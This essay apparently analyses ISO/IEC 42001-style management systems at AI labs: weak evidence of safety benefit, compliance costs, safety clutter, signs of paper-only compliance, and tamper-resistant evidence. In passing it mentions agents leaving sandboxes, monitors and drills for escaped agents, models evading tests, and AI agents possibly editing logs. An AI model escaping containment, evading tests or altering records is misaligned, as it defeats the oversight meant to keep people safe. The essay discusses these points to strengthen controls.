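ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has existed only since December 2023, and no study seems yet to have measured whether it reduces harm from AI systems. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites two empirical studies of organisations that adopted the standard, in logistics and in clinics. The reported benefits were resilience, reputation and customer trust. Customers may trust a certified company more even if its models are no safer. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both note that the certificate doesn't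 show that any particular system is safe.

Comparing certified labs with uncertified ones would repeat the mistake in the factory example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud hold certificates, and Meta and xAI are not on the published list of holders. If the certified labs had fewer incidents over the next two years, the certificates might have helped, or the companies that sought them might already have been more careful. There are also too few labs for researchers to match each certified lab with a similar uncertified one.

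Catastrophes are too rare to show whether management systems improve safety. Suppose ten labs each have a 1% chance per year of causing one, and a quality management system halves that chance at five of them. Over ten years, there is a 47% chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, in which case nobody learns whether the system worked. If a catastrophe does happen, the chance that it happens at a lab with the system is about one in three. Commentators would then probably conclude that the system had failed, although it had halved the risk. Similarly, King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because such rare events provide little information about any one company.

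Rapid change at AI labs also makes before-and-after studies harder to interpret. A study that compares two groups this way assumes that they would have followed similar paths without the new system. That is plausible for two pump factories, but a lab may replace its main model and give its agents new permissions within a few months. A rise in incidents could then mean that the controls failed or that the agents became more capable.

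Researchers could learn more from failures that happen often, such as releases of untested versions, late evaluations and agents leaving their sandboxes, but they would need comparable figures from every lab. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law required chemical plants to report the same substances in the same way every year. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A similar public record for AI labs would let outsiders check whether a lab improved after it adopted a management system, and whether labs without one improved just as much.

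A single lab could also run a small trial. Suppose 24 teams release models to other staff, and the lab plans to install software that blocks any version without a matching test record. It gives the software to 12 randomly chosen teams in January and to the rest in July. Until July, someone outside those teams counts untested releases from the access logs. If 6 of the first group's 400 releases are untested, compared with 18 of 400 in the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 trials, assuming releases are independent. But one hurried team might account for most of the 18, so the lab would also have to compare teams.

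The lab chooses the teams by lot, so more careful teams can't volunteer first. No team goes without the software for long, because every team eventually gets it. The trial would also be fast enough to be useful before the next generation of models arrives.

Even a clear success would not show that the lab had become less likely to cause a catastrophe. Elliott (2007), writing about chemical plants, stresses the need to separate a safety system's effects on everyday events from those on catastrophic failures. A plant can prevent falls and cuts without making its reactor less likely to explode. Likewise, a lab could test the right version of every model and still release a dangerous one if the test was too weak to detect the danger.

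## What compliance costs and how it turns into paperwork

If nobody can be sure how much safer a management system makes a lab, the burden it places on the lab matters. The system takes money and skilled staff time, and it delays work. Money is the easiest of the three to estimate and, for a frontier lab, probably the least important.

### The bill for a quality system

While preparing the AI Act, the European Commission paid for an estimate of compliance costs. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated these costs for a company with 100 employees and one AI product. It relied heavily on a single expert in health software at Philips. Six of the 11 people who gave feedback on his figures at a workshop thought they were the most realistic.

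| Cost in euros | New quality system | Upgrade of an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading | 80,100–160,100 | 5,380 |
| Training staff | 1,600 | 1,070 |
| Outside audit of the quality system | 32,550–65,100 | 32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | 62,550 | 62,550 |
| Documents describing the quality system | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Documents for one product and their review | 13,000–37,500 | 13,000–37,500 |
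| Total to set up | 193,000–330,050 | 117,750–174,800 |
| Each year afterwards | 71,400 | 71,400 |

The yearly cost is a €9,000 audit plus one full-time employee at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues concede that a company with an existing quality management system would employ that person anyway, so its extra cost may be closer to €9,000. The AI Act lets providers of hiring software and most other high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance. Without the outside audits and reviews, a new quality management system would cost €124,900 to €224,900.

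Audits may have become cheaper than Renda and colleagues expected. They allowed up to €65,100 for the main audit, or 42 days at €1,550 a day. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers, sets about 12 auditor days for a company with 86 to 125 people developing and running AI products. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists €2,390 a day for checking a quality system against the AI Act, so 12 days would cost €28,680. This estimate is rough because it combines the time for one kind of audit with the price of another. BSI also charges at least €13,068 to examine a product's technical documents, and an application fee of €6,535 for a company with up to ten sites.

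Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that such sums could cripple small companies. In his example, a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10% would lose 40% of its €1 million annual profit to a quality system costing "at least €400,000". But €400,000 is about the most that Renda and colleagues expected a new system to cost, including a product's paperwork and the first year's running costs. Their lowest figure for the same items, €264,400, would take 26% of the profit, and later years would take about 7%. Voss also objected, fairly, that AI developers earn far more than €32 an hour, which would raise the cost.

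According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the quality system out of their estimate of the Act's costs on the grounds that most AI companies already had one. Device makers may have one, but start-ups may not. Small companies also pay more per person. Renda and colleagues put the first-year cost for a 50-person company at €216,000 to €319,000, roughly 80% of the cost for a company twice that size. CEPA expects large companies to absorb the duplication between the international and European standards, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

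These amounts would be negligible for a frontier lab. Anthropic told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), or about $127,000 a minute. Even if a euro were worth $1.25, the highest first-year estimate, €401,450, would equal about four minutes of revenue.

A lab is much larger than Renda and colleagues' imaginary company, so its system would cost far more. If the system needed 200 people at $1 million each per year, it would cost $200 million a year. That is about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year and which the company reported as $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). It is just under 0.5% of OpenAI's run rate, which Fortune (2026) put at over $40 billion in August.

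### Skilled staff and delay

Qualified evaluators are harder to find than the money for compliance. Few people can design a good test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, and every hour they spend on forms is an hour they can't spend on testing. If 40 evaluators each spend six hours of a 40-hour week on records, the lab loses the equivalent of six full-time evaluators. It can't simply hire six clerks to keep the records, because whoever describes a test has to understand it.

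Renda and colleagues name delayed market entry as a major cost but don't estimate it. For a lab, it could exceed all the other costs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $183 million a day. If a three-week delay to a model cost the company only 5% of its revenue in that time, it would lose about $192 million, nearly as much as the 200 people cost in a year.

Some of this delay is unavoidable. If a thorough test takes three weeks, a lab can't release sooner without testing less or adding testers. But if the results then wait two weeks for a committee that meets once a month, the lab gains nothing from the wait. The lab should record testing time and waiting time separately. Otherwise, managers who complain about delay may shorten the tests instead of the wait.

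### Safety clutter

In 2018 the safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and their co-authors gave a name to work that people do in the name of safety but that doesn't make operations safer. They called it "safety clutter", and RMIT, an Australian university, uses their definition in a position paper. GetPodcast's *What is safety clutter*, an episode in which Rae and Provan discuss their research, covers three ways it arises. Applied to a lab, they might look like this:

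- Duplication: a team describes the same model's risks on separate forms for the European Union, California and a certifier.
- Generalisation: after a scare about weapons, the lab requires 500 hours of weapons testing even for a model that only transcribes speech.
- Overspecification: the procedure prescribes every step of a test, so an evaluator who thinks of a better attack needs an exception to try it.

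When two forms perform the same function, at least one is unnecessary. Rae says this of all activities, but it can be wrong about safeguards. A lab uses both a monitor and a network block to stop an escaping agent because one may fail.

The 2018 paper explains the problem with examples from organisations the researchers studied, but it doesn't measure how much clutter a typical company has or how many accidents result. Its explanation is still persuasive. According to myosh, a safety software company, nobody in those organisations had to show evidence before adding a safety activity. Removing one is riskier for a manager than adding one, because the manager will be blamed if an accident follows.

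A later study of construction found the same imbalance. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that corrective actions after serious events often became blanket requirements that also applied to work where the risk didn't exist. The CAPA procedure could cause the same problem. It sensibly has a company look for the same cause elsewhere, but it has no step for retiring a control that is no longer useful. A lab that investigates every failure well could still accumulate more rules than anyone can follow.

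### Forms on four tankers

Shipping shows how this affects people's work. The ISM Code, which created the designated person ashore, also requires ships to have a documented safety management system and a certificate. In *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, Bhattacharya (2012) studied two tanker companies with good reputations between 2006 and 2009. He interviewed 20 managers and 67 seafarers, reviewed company documents, and spent 49 days aboard on four voyages.

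On every voyage, officers spent several hours a week filling in forms and checklists, often in the evening or while on watch. They completed some late and made others up. One second officer spent part of a watch filling in planning forms that were meant to make the previous passage safer, and this distracted him from the current one.

Managers on land judged the ships largely by these documents. One auditor, who was also his company's safety manager, said that checking documentation was "the only thing I do". Managers traced accidents to crew members who hadn't followed procedures, and responded with more training and surveillance. The recommended causes on the incident forms included "lack of ability". Seafarers on short contracts feared that reporting an incident could cost them their next job, and one chief officer said that crews reported only damage and injuries.

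Bhattacharya blames job insecurity and distrust more than the forms, so less paperwork alone might not have helped. Lab engineers can find new jobs more easily than deckhands, and may object more openly to a useless form. The study also covers only two companies and doesn't show that paperwork caused accidents. Bhattacharya cites an analysis of 268 accidents in Greek shipping, which found that the share due to human error fell from about 64% to 52% after the Code took effect. Other changes, such as inspections by oil companies, may explain some of that fall, but the Code could have improved safety even if crews resented its forms.

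### Signs that compliance exists only on paper

Decoupling of paper and practice often leaves traces in the files. A reviewer could look for five of them at a lab.

| Sign | How to test for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff complete records after the event | Compare the date on the form with the time the software saved it and the time the test ran | An outage or emergency, which the record should mention |
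| Corrective actions end with "retrain staff" | Count them, then check whether the same failure came back after the training | Somebody did lack a skill |
| Risk assessments are identical | Ask an engineer what is new about a model, then look for it in the assessment | The models are almost the same |
| No release is ever delayed | Search for failed checks, and submit a dummy model that ought to fail | Teams fix problems before the formal check |
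| Exceptions become routine | Count how often staff renew each one, and ask who last refused a renewal | The rule is wrong and needs changing |

Retraining staff costs little, is quick to document, and sometimes works. But if a lab closes 18 of 20 corrective actions with retraining, its investigators are probably stopping before they find the underlying causes.

A perfect release record is also suspicious. If an honest check would hold up one release in ten, the chance of 40 releases in a row passing is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Before accusing anyone, the reviewer should look at earlier drafts and test runs. If teams found and fixed several problems the week before the formal check, the controls are working well.

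### Yearly audits and instant documents

AI labs have two features that shipping companies in 2009 did not. The first is how quickly their policies and models change. After the initial certification, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor returns each year for about a third of the original time, or about four days for the company that needed 12, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into force in under five months of 2026, so an auditor who visits once a year could easily examine a superseded policy and a model that customers no longer use.

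More frequent visits would multiply the cost. A lab could instead make each release trigger its own check. *Design of a Quality Management System* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2024) describes a prototype that connects directly to an AI system, tests it and documents the results. It was tried on a small language model with three measures of performance, one of robustness and one of explainability. None of these would detect a dangerous capability, but the design could include harder tests, and the record would come directly from the test rather than from someone's memory.

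The other feature is that AI can write a procedure, a risk assessment or a year of meeting minutes with almost no human effort. This could give evaluators back much of their lost time, because an AI system could draft the record from the test logs and an evaluator could correct it in ten minutes.

AI also makes the document much weaker as evidence. A detailed 40-page risk assessment once took an engineer perhaps two weeks, so its existence was a sign that someone had thought about the risk. Suppose half of a lab's teams really assess their models, and that before AI, 90% of those teams produced a detailed document while 20% of the others faked one. A reviewer holding such a document could be about 82% confident that the work was real (0.9 ÷ 1.1). If AI raises the figures to 95% and 90%, that confidence drops to 51%, barely above the 50% the reviewer would have without the document.

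AI also defeats one of the tests in the table, which is to look for identical wording in copied risk assessments. A model can phrase the same empty assessment in 40 ways, so reviewers would have to check whether each document contains facts that only a real test could have produced. They could use AI to help them read, but it may add errors. Germer (2026) cites recent failures at large firms in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* to argue that invented content is a serious problem for AI in auditing.

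### Evidence that is harder to fake

Reviewers therefore need evidence that a team can't produce just by writing well:

- Timestamped logs come from the computers that ran the test. The lab should store them where neither the team nor its AI agents can edit them. It could also send an outsider a daily digital fingerprint of the logs, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents.
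- Blocked releases cost the lab something. A reviewer can match the block to the launch plan, the repair and the later retest.
- In an interview, a reviewer can ask an evaluator which result was surprising and what the team tried next. Someone who only signed the form will struggle to answer.
- Unannounced sampling prevents staff from preparing the chosen files. If one record in ten is false and the reviewer can recognise a false one, a random sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one.

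All of these can fail. For example, a nervous evaluator who did excellent work may interview badly, and a lab could stage a blocked release. But several teams would have to cooperate to deceive a reviewer who compares all four, whereas one person can fake a report with a language model.

### Choosing which controls to keep

Defenders of management systems reply that a lab without one still spends time on the work, because staff improvise it. Suppose a lab makes 30 releases a year, and for each one the team spends 40 hours working out which tests apply and who must approve them. A written procedure takes 300 hours to produce and 100 hours a year to maintain, and cuts the 40 hours to 15. That saves 750 hours a year across all releases. After subtracting the time spent on the procedure, the lab saves 350 hours in the first year and 650 in each later year.

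Procedures also preserve knowledge when staff leave. On one of the tankers, Bhattacharya found engineers who ignored the official system and used their own manual. It contained diagrams of the ship's pipes, step-by-step instructions and descriptions of hazards that earlier crews had met. The engineers were happy to use a manual that helped them do the job. They kept it up to date, and it had outlasted a change of management company. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be a short guide to how past models evaded a particular test, written by the people who run the test.

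An expert group that studied the ISM Code for the International Maritime Organization came to a similar view. The group saw tangible benefits where companies embraced the Code, but recommended less paperwork and merging overlapping documents, according to a circular from Deutsche Flagge, the German flag administration. Labs could already do some of this merging. The law firm CMS notes that the draft European standard EN 18286 mapped its requirements to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so most organisations can adapt what they have.

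To decide what to keep, a lab can ask of each control what failure it is meant to prevent, how much time it takes and what it has changed. Rae and Provan suggest considering an activity's contribution to safety, how confident people are in that contribution, and whether they agree about it. The people who do the work should be among those asked. An invented yearly review might look like this:

| Control | Hours a year | What it changed | Decision |
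|---|---|---|---|
| Software compares the tested and released versions | 60 | Stopped four wrong versions | Keep |
| Three separate risk forms for each model | 900 | The second and third forms added nothing | Merge into one |
| Full weapons review of speech transcription models | 400 | Nothing | Replace with a short check that the model does nothing else |
| Drill for cutting off an escaped agent | 40 | No escapes, but one emergency number was out of date | Keep |

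A lab shouldn't remove every control that caught nothing last year. A safeguard against a rare disaster may go unused for a decade, so the lab has to judge it by whether it works in a drill.

According to myosh, even deliberate attempts to simplify safety work tend to add clutter by producing rules that are too general. Safety Labs' *How To Reduce Safety Clutter*, an interview with Rae, concludes that limiting new activities is easier than removing old ones. A lab could therefore give each new control an owner and an expiry date, after which someone would have to justify keeping it. Controls that block an irreversible step, such as releasing a model's weights, should stay in force until someone outside the product team agrees to remove them.
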